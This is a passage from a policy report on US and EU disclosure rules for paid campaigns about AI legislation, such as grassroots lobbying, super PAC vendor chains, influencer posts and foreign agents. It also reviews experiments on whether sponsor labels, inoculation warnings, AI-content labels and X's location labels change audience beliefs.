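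The size of the list would not reveal this. If the percentages were reversed, the same advertising budget could have bought 500,000 names just as easily. A safety group with a list of that size would have reached only about 0.3 per cent of the people who want more regulation. Some of Build American AI's advertisements were also so vague that not everyone on its list necessarily belongs among the 21 million.

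## What disclosure law covers and what it misses

The public can find out who paid for a campaign from a *disclosure*, which is a report the sponsor files with an authority, or a *disclaimer*, which is a notice on the message itself. In the United States, federal law requires them mainly in four situations: when someone is paid to contact officials, when a message concerns an election, when someone is paid to endorse a product, and when a foreign principal directs the work. An American company that pays to change what the public thinks about an AI bill can avoid all four.

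### Lobbying Congress and lobbying the public

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people paid to contact members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials. A consultancy must register a client if it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from the work and an employee both makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. An organisation that uses its own staff must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter. Registrants report the client, the issues and the total sum to the House and Senate within 20 days of the end of each quarter.

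Paying to persuade the public to contact Congress does not trigger registration. Build American AI could spend $600,000 on advertisements to recruit "advocates" without filing a lobbying report, as long as it did not also lobby officials directly. Some organisations that do register calculate their lobbying total using the tax code's definition, which includes appeals to the public. But they report a single figure, so a reader cannot tell how much paid for grassroots lobbying.

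The Senate considered closing this gap in January 2007. Section 220 of an ethics bill would have required consultancies to report paid efforts to stimulate grassroots lobbying once they received or spent $25,000 for this work in a quarter. It exempted appeals to an organisation's own members and appeals to fewer than 500 people. The American Civil Liberties Union and several conservative groups opposed the section as a burden on ordinary advocacy. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah moved to delete it, and the Senate agreed, 55 to 43.

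The rest of the bill became law that year, including a rule on coalitions. A registrant must now name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to its lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. If an AI company set up a coalition of charities to lobby Congress, the company's name should appear in the filings. The rule does not apply to a coalition that only campaigns in public or in a state capital. It also does not require anyone to tell the charities who is paying when they are asked to join.

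### Election advertising

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) receives much more detailed reports. Super PACs must name donors who give more than $200 in a year and anyone they pay more than $200. They must also report advertising for or against a candidate, usually within 48 hours of spending $10,000, or within 24 hours of spending $1,000 in the last weeks before a vote. The advertisements need a disclaimer.

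Federal election disclosure rules do not cover a nonprofit's advertisement about an AI bill if the advertisement does not mention a candidate. If it names a candidate without asking for a vote, the nonprofit must report it to the FEC only when it runs on television or radio shortly before an election, so the nonprofit could run the same advertisement online without reporting it.

Paid influencer posts are another gap. In 2022 the FEC extended its disclaimer rule to messages that a sponsor pays to place on someone else's website or platform, but it has no rule that specifically requires influencers to add a disclaimer when a campaign pays them to post on their own accounts. A super PAC must still report the payment, but if it pays influencers through an agency, the public may see only the agency's name.

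Donors can also hide behind other organisations. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used FEC filings to trace money from Public First Action, the advocacy nonprofit that Anthropic supports, to three super PACs:

$15.4 million + $7.9 million + $1 million = $24.3 million.

The super PACs named Public First Action as the donor, as the law requires. Anthropic had given to that nonprofit on the condition that its gifts not pay for election work. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, the super PACs' money came from its other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify.

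The practice extends beyond AI. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that a group of Democratic super PACs attributed at least $26 million to a nonprofit formed weeks earlier. Other groups deliberately start spending so late that their first list of donors is not due until after the vote. *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that, by mid-June 2026, super PACs that did not have to name their donors before polling day had spent more than $48 million on congressional primaries.

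Tax law requires little more disclosure from a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Its annual return is public and lists its officers, its total income and its five highest-paid contractors who received more than $100,000. But since 2020 these groups have not had to report their donors' names, even to the tax authorities, though they must keep a record of them. With an extension, a group can file its return for 2026 as late as November 2027, a year after the midterm elections.

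### Two companies in Delaware

Naming a super PAC's donors does not reveal who did its work. Leading the Future, the pro-industry super PAC, has named its main donors, but most of its network's spending in 2026 went through two companies about which almost nothing is known.

On 5 May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against two super PACs in the network. American Mission supports Republicans, and Think Big supports Democrats. The complaint describes where their money had gone by the end of April:

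| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
| Payments to that company | $4,152,882 | $6,499,447 |
| Share of its total spending | 95% | 97% |
| Company formed | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Company's reported address | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada | Mailbox service in Sparks, Nevada |

Neither company had a website. Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future funded, and Lantern had no other known clients. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, direct mail, text messages, and television and print advertising, services that usually come from several specialist firms. The complaint concludes that the two companies were passing the money on to other vendors.

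Ten of the payments are exactly $25 more than a multiple of $500, including three of $20,025 for "strategy consulting". Think Big also reported a separate $25 payment to Lantern as a "payment processing fee". The extra $25 would make sense if the companies were adding a bank charge to another firm's round invoice, although an ordinary contractor might also bill its client for bank charges.

Hiring a contractor that hires others is legal. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee did not have to list the firms its media consultant paid. The consultant was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length (with each side looking after its own interests) and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern do not meet these conditions, so the super PACs should have named the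 firms that did the work.

Earlier cases show why a campaign might want to hide who it is paying. Louis "Woody" Jenkins, who ran for the Senate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted routing payments for automated calls through his media firm because the company making the calls was connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to hide payments to an Iowa state senator for his support. Both campaigns settled with the FEC.

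Saurav Ghosh, one of the lawyers who signed the complaint, speculates in Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the AI network's vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism, or to avoid upsetting clients in one party by working for a network that supports both. Ghosh also describes a separate complaint against Lead Left PAC, which bought advertisements in Democratic primaries and, some press reports suggest, had Republican backing. American political firms tend to work for one party, so the names of the PAC's vendors could have helped show who was behind it.

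The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with campaign finance law, according to the published abstract of Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. Leading the Future has also told WIRED that its tactics are legal. Its lawyers could point to a 2022 decision on a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, which alleged that his committees hid payments through two firms. Three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss that complaint because, in their view, a committee has to name a subcontractor only if the company it paid was a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center (2022) went to court over the dismissal.

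The case for investigating the AI super PACs looks strong to an outsider, because two unconnected start-ups would be unlikely to share a formation date, a type of address and a network of clients. But this evidence does not prove that the companies did no work of their own, and only their contracts and bank records could show whether they did.

The payments continued after the complaint. In June, American Mission (2026) reported paying Summit Ridge another $220,616.55 for advertising and text messages about Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma congressman. The figures that Bot Mutiny took from The Intercept's analysis add up to $38.7 million in payments from the network to the two companies by late October.

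No one had ruled on the complaint by early December. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and for most of the previous 19 months it had only two members. The FEC said its staff could still process complaints and responses. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that more than 300 enforcement matters had built up, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees who would bring the commission to four members, all of whom would have to agree to open an investigation.

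Even if the Campaign Legal Center wins, a large gap would remain. An established agency with several clients could still hire an influencer firm, and neither the agency nor the super PAC would have to name the firm. This makes astroturfing harder to detect, because investigators may have to trace a chain of contractors to reach the sponsor, as they did in New Orleans, and the rules allow a campaign to keep much of such a chain off the public record.

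The public is unlikely to learn who owns the two companies either. Delaware does not require a limited liability company to name its owners when it registers. A 2021 federal law would have made many small companies report their owners confidentially to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### Paid praise for products and for bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has clear rules for influencers who promote products. Under its Endorsement Guides, influencers must prominently disclose any connection with the seller, such as a fee or a free product, that viewers would not expect and that might affect how much they trust the recommendation. The FTC can take action against the seller as well as the influencer.

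The FTC's disclosure rules rest on a law against deceptive practices in commerce. A video-maker who takes $5,000 to praise an AI company's chatbot must disclose the payment. If the company instead paid for a video praising a bill that protected the company from lawsuits, the video would generally count as political speech, and the FTC's rules would not apply. The agency also has little authority over nonprofits, except those that bring economic benefits to their business members, as trade associations do.

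Some posts will be hard to classify. For example, a company might sponsor a video that warns about the dangers of Chinese AI and ends by recommending the company's own model. The FTC could reasonably treat this as an advertisement for the model. If the video instead ended by asking viewers to support "American AI", the FTC would have a much weaker case, even if the company expected to gain more from that version.

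In 2024 the FTC banned fake consumer reviews, including ones written by AI, and the sale of fake followers to people who use them for commercial purposes. The 686 X accounts that Linvill and Warren found posting AI-written political messages would probably fall outside the ban because they were not selling anything.

### Foreign principals

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is the one federal law that covers paid persuasion on almost any public issue, but it applies only when the client is foreign. It dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about Nazi propaganda. People in the United States who do political or publicity work at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, must register with the Justice Department within 10 days and update their details every six months. They must also label the material they distribute and file copies within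 48 hours. The principal can be a government, company, charity or individual, though the law has several exemptions. A grant from abroad, like those to some groups opposing data centres, does not trigger these requirements unless the donor also asks for or directs particular political work.

The Tenet Media case shows that FARA can reach secret foreign funding of political commentary. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against two Russian employees of the state broadcaster RT for conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. Prosecutors said the two employees had secretly put nearly $10 million into Tenet, a Tennessee company that published political videos. Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues (2024) report in *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* that Tenet recruited five American commentators and one Canadian for its launch in November 2023.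 Tenet's two Canadian founders dealt with the Russians, but prosecutors said at least two of the commentators had been told the money came from a wealthy European investor, who did not exist.

Bridgman and colleagues found that Russian operatives had covert editorial control, but that few of the influencers knew. They also concluded that Russia had chosen people whose views already suited its aims. If an American technology company had paid the same commentators through an invented investor to criticise AI regulation, FARA would not have applied, and no other federal law would routinely have required the company to identify itself.

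Prosecutors have since become less likely to bring such cases. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to limit criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". It is unclear whether the Tenet case would qualify, because the accused were a foreign government's employees but were accused of paying for videos.

Bondi told the department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance, but an unregistered foreign agent can avoid a civil order to register by stopping work before the government sues. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not force the casino developer Steve Wynn to register for work he had allegedly done for China, because any such relationship had ended. The law remains in force, and the Justice Department's warning to demonstrators in September 2026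 shows that officials may still interpret it broadly.

### What the states add

Many states go further than Congress. In 2010 the economist Jeffrey Milyo, a critic of these laws, counted 36 states that regulated grassroots lobbying in some form. Their requirements range from simple registration to regular reports of contributors and spending.

Washington State has one of the broadest disclosure laws. It covers anyone who spends more than a set amount on a public campaign to influence state legislation, even if they never meet a legislator. The threshold was originally $500 in a month or $1,000 in three months. Sponsors must register with the state's Public Disclosure Commission and report who they are working with, who their contributors are and what they spend. Amendments in 2023 shortened the registration deadline and required sponsors to identify themselves in the campaign's advertising.

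In California, a person or organisation that spends $5,000 in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulation must file a report after the quarter ends. The total includes the cost of urging other people to contact officials. Committees campaigning on a ballot measure must report their donors and name their largest funders in many advertisements. OpenAI's name appeared in the child-safety coalition's state filing because of these rules.

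California and Texas have also written rules for paid influencers. Under California's rules, in effect since 2024, anyone whom a committee pays to post about a candidate or ballot measure must disclose the payment in the post and name the committee. The committee must tell them about this requirement. The state's regulator can ask a court to order an influencer to comply but cannot fine them for leaving out the disclosure.

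The Texas rule followed a 2023 Texas Tribune report that a firm called Influenceable had paid young influencers to defend the state's attorney general before his impeachment trial. (Johnston later suspected the same firm of organising posts against an AI chip bill.) In 2024, the Texas Ethics Commission made clear that influencers must disclose payment for political advertising. But neither the Texas rule nor California's applies to posts about an ordinary bill in the legislature. Even if the dozen influencers who attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 had lived in one of those states, its rule would not have required them to say whether anyone had paid them.

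### The European Union's broader rule

The European Union's rules on political advertising cover campaigns about legislation as well as elections. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers messages from political parties and candidates. It also covers messages, usually paid for, that are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. People who express their own political opinions without payment are exempt.

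Each advertisement must carry a label identifying it as political and naming the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also identify the election or law concerned. A linked notice gives further details, including how much the sponsor paid and where the money came from. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy political advertising about it. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover.

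Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU instead of complying. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025, blaming unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Their withdrawal shut out charities and campaign groups that would have been willing to identify themselves, but anyone can still pay influencers directly. The resulting posts still need a label, but an influencer who leaves it out is harder to catch because the payment bypasses the platform's advertising system.

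The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on how a message was made. Since August 2026, people dealing directly with an AI system must generally be told that they are, and publishers must label realistic fake images, audio and video. Publishers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

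The news site Acutus shows how hard the last exception could be to apply. If it had published for European readers, its operator might have argued that the person who marked problems as resolved had reviewed each article. A regulator would have had to decide whether 44 seconds of clicking was a real review. The email from "Michael Chen" would have been a simpler case, because the rule on AI systems that deal with people has no exception for editorial review. Neither rule would have required the operator to disclose who was paying for the site.

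### Five campaigns under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to five kinds of campaign, assuming each concerns a proposed AI law and mentions no candidate.

| Campaign | Who must report in the US, to whom and when | What EU law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Paid sign-up drive | No report to Congress for the drive alone. A nonprofit sponsor files an annual tax return, up to 10½ months after its year ends. For a state bill in California, the sponsor reports to the state each quarter once it spends $5,000. | A label on each advertisement, naming the sponsor and the law concerned |
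| Influencer post | Nothing from the influencer. The sponsor may have to report the cost in states that regulate grassroots lobbying. | A label on the paid post |
| Company-funded coalition | If the coalition lobbies Congress, its lobbyist registers with the House and Senate within 45 days and reports quarterly. The filings name a company that pays more than $5,000 a quarter and helps direct the work. | A label on paid advertisements, naming the coalition and any company that controls it |
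| Anonymous news site | Nothing, unless a foreign principal directs it | The site names its owners and labels AI-written articles that nobody has properly reviewed |
| Foreign account network | An agent in the US registers with the Justice Department within 10 days and files copies of material within 48 hours. Operators who stay abroad have no American agent to register. | No sponsor's report for unpaid posts, but large platforms must assess and reduce the risks |

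The European Media Freedom Act requires news sites to name their owners. The platforms' duties come from a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

United States law requires the least disclosure when the audience knows least about who is behind a message. Build American AI's name was on its sign-up drive, so a reader could look up the organization, but the law did not require Acutus to name anyone.

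The foreign network is the hardest to regulate through disclosure. Its operators intend to deceive, will not register and are often beyond the reach of US law. A registration law is mainly useful against people they hire in the United States.

### Anonymity and the Constitution

Any American law that extends these duties must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and association. The Supreme Court has usually upheld election disclosure rules but has given more protection to individuals and to private donor lists.

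In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Ohio could not impose a general ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 over leaflets she handed out against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A strict ban on posing as a group would also have applied to her, though she had written the leaflets herself and had no hidden sponsor.

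*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclosure and disclaimer rules, which the Court said helped voters "make informed decisions". The rules applied to commercials for a film about Hillary Clinton, even though the commercials did not tell anyone how to vote.

The Court was less tolerant in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state their major donors' names in confidence so it could investigate fraud. But it seldom used the lists for this and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. Supporters of the groups that sued had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three because California had not tailored it narrowly to its purpose.

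None of these cases decides whether Congress could require reports on paid grassroots lobbying, but *United States v. Harriss* (1954) offers some support. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law after interpreting it to cover direct pressure on Congress, including through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". In 2009, a federal appeals court also upheld the 2007 coalition rule, despite the National Association of Manufacturers' argument that disclosure would expose its members to harassment. A law limited to large paid campaigns would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld, while one that required every supporter's name would probably be struck down.

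The practical objections are also serious. In a 2007 experiment, Milyo asked 255 people to complete state disclosure forms for an imaginary ballot campaign, and on average they got only 41 per cent of the tasks right. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such laws, published the study, but anyone who has read the forms will find the result believable. A large company can hire a lawyer to complete them, while a group of residents opposing a data centre might give up or pay a fine for an honest mistake.

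A high spending threshold would spare most small groups. The 2007 proposal set it at $25,000 a quarter, far more than McIntyre's leaflets cost. At the $1.00 to $1.20 that Build American AI paid for each name, a campaign could recruit about 21,000 to 25,000 people in a quarter before it had to report. The threshold should apply to the sponsor's total spending, because a sponsor could otherwise hire ten consultancies for $24,000 each and report none of the $240,000.

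For businesses, the extra work should be modest. The tax code forbids them to deduct the cost of trying to influence the public on legislation, so they already have to track that spending.

Harassment is harder to deal with, and people on both sides of the AI debate have reason to worry about it, as the attacks on Sam Altman show. An engineer at an AI company who gave $50,000 to a safety group might fear for their career if the gift became public. The Supreme Court has allowed exemptions from disclosure for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals, as it did for the Socialist Workers Party in 1982. But a group has to go to court or persuade a regulator to get an exemption, and a nervous donor may not wait for the result.

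A law could reduce that risk by treating companies and individuals differently. It could require large campaigns to name every company that funds them on their advertisements and recruitment emails, but to name individual donors only above a much higher threshold, so that ordinary supporters stay anonymous. The child-safety groups would then have seen OpenAI's name before they joined. The law would not identify a billionaire who gave just under the individual threshold. It would also not identify a company that paid through a nonprofit, unless it required the nonprofit to name the original source of the money.

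## Whether disclosure and warnings change what audiences believe

A law that names the companies behind a campaign could work in four ways. Audiences might notice the sponsor. They might then correct their judgement, either by trusting the message less or by no longer mistaking it for public opinion. Campaigners might behave differently because they expect exposure. And investigators might be able to trace the money. A law can achieve one of these effects without the others. For example, few people who saw Build American AI's advertisements will have looked them up in Google and Meta's public records, but a reporter did, and could then estimate what the group had paid for its list.

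### Whether people see the label

Many people never look at the small print that identifies a political advertisement. Jost et al. (2023) tracked the eyes of 177 students as they scrolled through a mock Facebook feed, in which one German party's advertisement appeared among six ordinary posts. The advertisement carried one of three disclaimers. Afterwards the researchers asked the students how many posts had been sponsored, and counted "one" as correct.

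| Disclaimer | Looked at it | Remembered one sponsored post |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 36% | 10% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by" the party | 41% | 18% |
| The same words in a blue frame around the advertisement | 43% | 49% |

The differences in looking could easily be due to chance, but the differences in memory are too large for that. The comparison is still rough, because only 74 students saw the two longer disclaimers, and the researchers had tested the short one months earlier. Even with the frame, about half the students did not remember the advertisement. *Invisible transparency*, an American eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, found that users paid some attention to Facebook's disclosure. But Jost et al. note that changing the wording did not make people more likely to recognise the post as an advertisement.

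Wording matters more on influencers' posts, where the usual hashtags can be obscure. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, tested a range of labels for its *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing research report*. "Paid Partnership" and "#ad" were among the most consistently effective, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label. Seventy per cent of the British online population wanted to understand how influencers had been rewarded.

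X recently introduced its own "Paid Partnership" label. The Miami Herald describes an influencer who charges $15,000 for posts that begin with "BREAKING" or "DEVELOPING" and has started to put the label on some of them. The label shows that somebody paid for a post, but not who. On the posts that carried Urban Legend's tracking links, it would have revealed that there was a sponsor, but not whether that sponsor was a chip company or a safety group.

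### What a sponsor's name does to an advertisement

*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an attack ad from an unknown group worked better than the same ad from a rival candidate, but disclosing the group's donors removed the advantage. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. If people read the disclaimer, disclosure may therefore weaken a disguised sponsor without helping an honest group funded by small donations.

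Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested several disclaimers on 2,020 people recruited online. Participants watched an advertisement from a fictional group, USA Forward, attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the disclaimer. Listing the group's top donors, with the millions each had given, slightly reduced the advertisement's effect. More people would still vote for him after seeing that list than after seeing a disclaimer stating that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". But the results with the donor list did not differ reliably from those with no disclaimer, so its benefit is uncertain.

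The admission of secrecy had a surprisingly weak effect, given the results of an earlier experiment. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky varied what people learned about the interests behind an attack advertisement. Raw Story (2013) reported that a news article about the group's secrecy damaged the advertisement more than naming its top donors did. The results may differ because an article has more room to explain why secrecy matters than a clause at the end of an advertisement. If so, press coverage of the secret donors to Build American AI or Public First Action could affect readers more than any disclaimer the two groups might add to their advertisements.

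A disclaimer can also satisfy the law without telling people much about who is behind an advertisement. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, changed the organisation's name and logo on real British Facebook advertisements and asked Labour and Conservative supporters how much they trusted each one. In the first experiment, trust was about one point higher on a seven-point scale when an advertisement carried the name of the supporter's own party rather than the opposing party. Supporters also trusted advertisements more under the name of an unfamiliar, neutral-sounding group than under the opposing party's. One of the advertisements had really come from Keep Britain Afloat, a campaign with ties to the trade union Unite and through it to Labour. Conservatives trusted it about as much under that name as under their own party's.

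Stafford and colleagues then kept the neutral branding and changed only the small print giving the promoter's name and address, which British law now requires. Among 1,108 party supporters, naming their own party rather than the other one made no reliable difference. The only reliable effects were greater interest and trust when the small print gave a meaningless name than when it named the opposing party. A rule that accepts a name such as "American Mission" therefore lets a sponsor keep much of the benefit of hiding its identity, unless the notice must also name whoever funds the group.

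All these experiments probably overstate the effect of disclosure in a real campaign, where people hear several arguments and already have opinions. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, showed 327 students real advertisements about Californian ballot measures, sometimes after a mock newspaper editorial arguing the other side. The editorial changed support for every measure, while naming a credible funder had small and inconsistent effects. The students were mostly liberal and unusually well informed, but voters in a hard-fought campaign have also heard both sides before they see the disclaimer.

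### Warning people about staged comments

Sockpuppet accounts don't disclose what they are, so the alternative is to warn people in advance. Psychologists call this *inoculation*. They show people a weakened form of the manipulation together with a rebuttal, hoping this will help them resist the manipulation when they encounter it later. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested three versions of inoculation on 2,353 people who read pro-Russian comments posing as the views of ordinary readers. The comments changed people's opinions. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, inoculation worked only if it rebutted the exact argument people later read, and the protection was gone after two weeks.

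In a companion paper, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few staged comments were enough to bias readers' impressions of what the public thinks. Again, only the specific rebuttal helped, and only briefly. This is discouraging for efforts to prepare the public for astroturfing in general, but more useful to an organisation that can guess what its attackers will write. In an experiment with 534 people, Boman (2023, *Protecting Against Disinformation*) found that inoculation against astroturf attacks on an organisation worked better than staying silent.

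*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run with the American racial justice organisation Color of Change, that showed the organisation's posts to about a million Facebook users. The posts appeared with no comments, two supporting comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43 per cent and clicks on the link by 15 per cent. Both increases were from small numbers, and the extra clicks came from only 0.034 per cent of users, or about one in 3,000.

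Because engagement does not show whether readers agree with a post, Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position and cut donations to it by 7.2 per cent, while supportive comments increased the time people spent on the post but little else. The comments came from real users, so the experiment did not test astroturfing. But a reader who cannot tell a staged comment from a real one should react to both in the same way. If so, a sponsor would gain more by planting criticism under its opponents' posts than by planting praise under its own.

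### Messages written by machines

Several governments have proposed or adopted labels for AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet it changed the message's effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Participants may not have needed protection from these messages, which were factual arguments that could be sound whoever wrote them.

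A warning about the chatbot's motive worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments, the notice reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no measurable additional effect.

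This seems to contradict the findings of Zerback and colleagues, whose general warnings failed. The most likely reason for the difference is the setting. Orchinik and Rand's participants knew they were talking to a machine, read the warning just before the conversation, and gave their final answers just after it. The experiments do not show whether the protection would have lasted two weeks.

Such a notice would also not reach people who do not know they are talking to software. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. A warning could have protected the forum's users only by making them suspicious of everyone on it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in 1,532 of the accounts' comments. It describes how the accounts argued, so it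 cannot be used to estimate how many people they persuaded.

### The cost to genuine groups

General suspicion has a price. Suppose that 100 groups campaign on AI and five of them are fronts. A well-publicised exposure lowers trust in each front by 30 points and in each genuine group by 3. The total loss is

5 × 30 = 150 points for the fronts and 95 × 3 = 285 points for the genuine groups.

Each honest group would lose only a little, but together they would bear almost two-thirds of the damage because there are so many of them. For the same reason, an accurate bot detector can flag mostly real people.

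Experiments could test whether exposure spills over in this way. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI after their warning, which is encouraging, but people may not react to chatbots as they do to charities. A direct test would show some participants a report exposing a front group and others an unrelated story, then ask everyone how much they trust a real charity working on the same issue. It should also compare reports that merely call the movement fake with reports that explain how the reporter traced the money, since only the latter give readers a way to tell front groups from real ones.

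### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account appears to be based, under "About this account" on the profile page. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that some vocal "Make America Great Again" accounts turned out to be foreign. Axios (2025) described several accounts that claimed to belong to Trump-supporting women but were based in Thailand. Researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found others in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa that had spread misleading claims about American politics, according to Fortune (2025).

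Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted some early locations were wrong because the company had estimated them with an older process. *X’s messy About This Account rollout has caused utter chaos* reports that X also showed the country where each account was created, but soon withdrew that information, which was unreliable for older accounts. By 24 November Bier claimed accuracy of "nearly 99.9%". Euronews found its own account placed first in the United States and then in France. Even at 99.9% accuracy, X would mislabel 100,000 of every 100 million accounts, and some of their owners would face accusations of being foreign agents.

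Chuai, Renault and colleagues (*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, 2026) measured how X's location labels affected 8,200 accounts that claimed to be American and mentioned politics in their profiles. The labels confirmed the claim for half of the accounts and contradicted it for the other half. The researchers followed both groups for seven weeks before X introduced the labels and fourteen weeks after.

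After the labels appeared, posting by contradicted accounts fell by 13.1 per cent relative to confirmed accounts. The fall was 29.2 per cent for accounts in Africa and 24.4 per cent for those in Asia, but only about 1 per cent for those in Europe, which could be chance. Chuai and colleagues suggest that more of the European mismatches may be innocent, because Americans are more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. Replies to Americans fell by about 10 per cent, and hostile replies fell by more.

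X's location labels changed what some account holders did, but audiences hardly reacted. The average post from an account contradicted by its label drew as many replies and reposts as before. Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025) quotes Bier's figure of more than 360 million uses of the feature soon after its launch, so people were curious. But the label is on the profile page, and most readers see posts in their feed.

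The study is good evidence because the two groups had been moving in parallel before the labels appeared, but it is weaker evidence of foreign political influence than the early headlines suggested. The contradicted accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and shared more material resembling scams, and they did not lean toward either party. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of them and 14 of the others. Most of the accusations about AI money describe American sponsors hiring American influencers, which a country label cannot expose. Labels can still help investigators, and X's warnings that a location might be wrong were among the clues that the 400 accounts defending Nvidia's Jensen Huang were fake.

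China had tried a stricter version in April 2022, when the social network Weibo began showing each user's province, or country if abroad, beside every post and comment. In *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) monitored 165 government and media accounts, recording comments every few minutes to capture them before censors removed them. Users abroad, the policy's intended target, did not withdraw, and their comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post.

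After the Chinese location label appeared, comments from outside the province on posts about local issues fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, and critical comments became rarer. Hostile replies about people's home regions had surged, and Yang and Xu think this drove outsiders away more than fear of the state did. The Chinese label was much easier to see than X's, which may be why it did more harm. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that X's version also exposes users to privacy violations and to repression by foreign governments. The tool does not distinguish between scammers and exiles who give a false location to avoid the police back home.

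### What reporting laws have changed

X's labels are a platform's design choice. Comparable evidence for laws that make campaigns file reports would have to show that hidden campaigning fell after a law took effect, and fell by more than in places without one. Two studies often cited in this debate concern the burdens of disclosure. Milyo (2007), in *Campaign Finance Red Tape*, measured how badly ordinary people fill in the forms. *Disclosing disclosure* (2016) describes a planned field experiment in which American congressional candidates in 2012 would have told potential donors that their names, addresses and employers would appear online. The candidates were afraid to do this, and the experiment never took place. Their fear suggests that disclosure puts off some small donors, though it is evidence of what candidates believed, not of what donors did. Neither study measured hidden campaigning,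 so neither shows that a reporting law reduces it.

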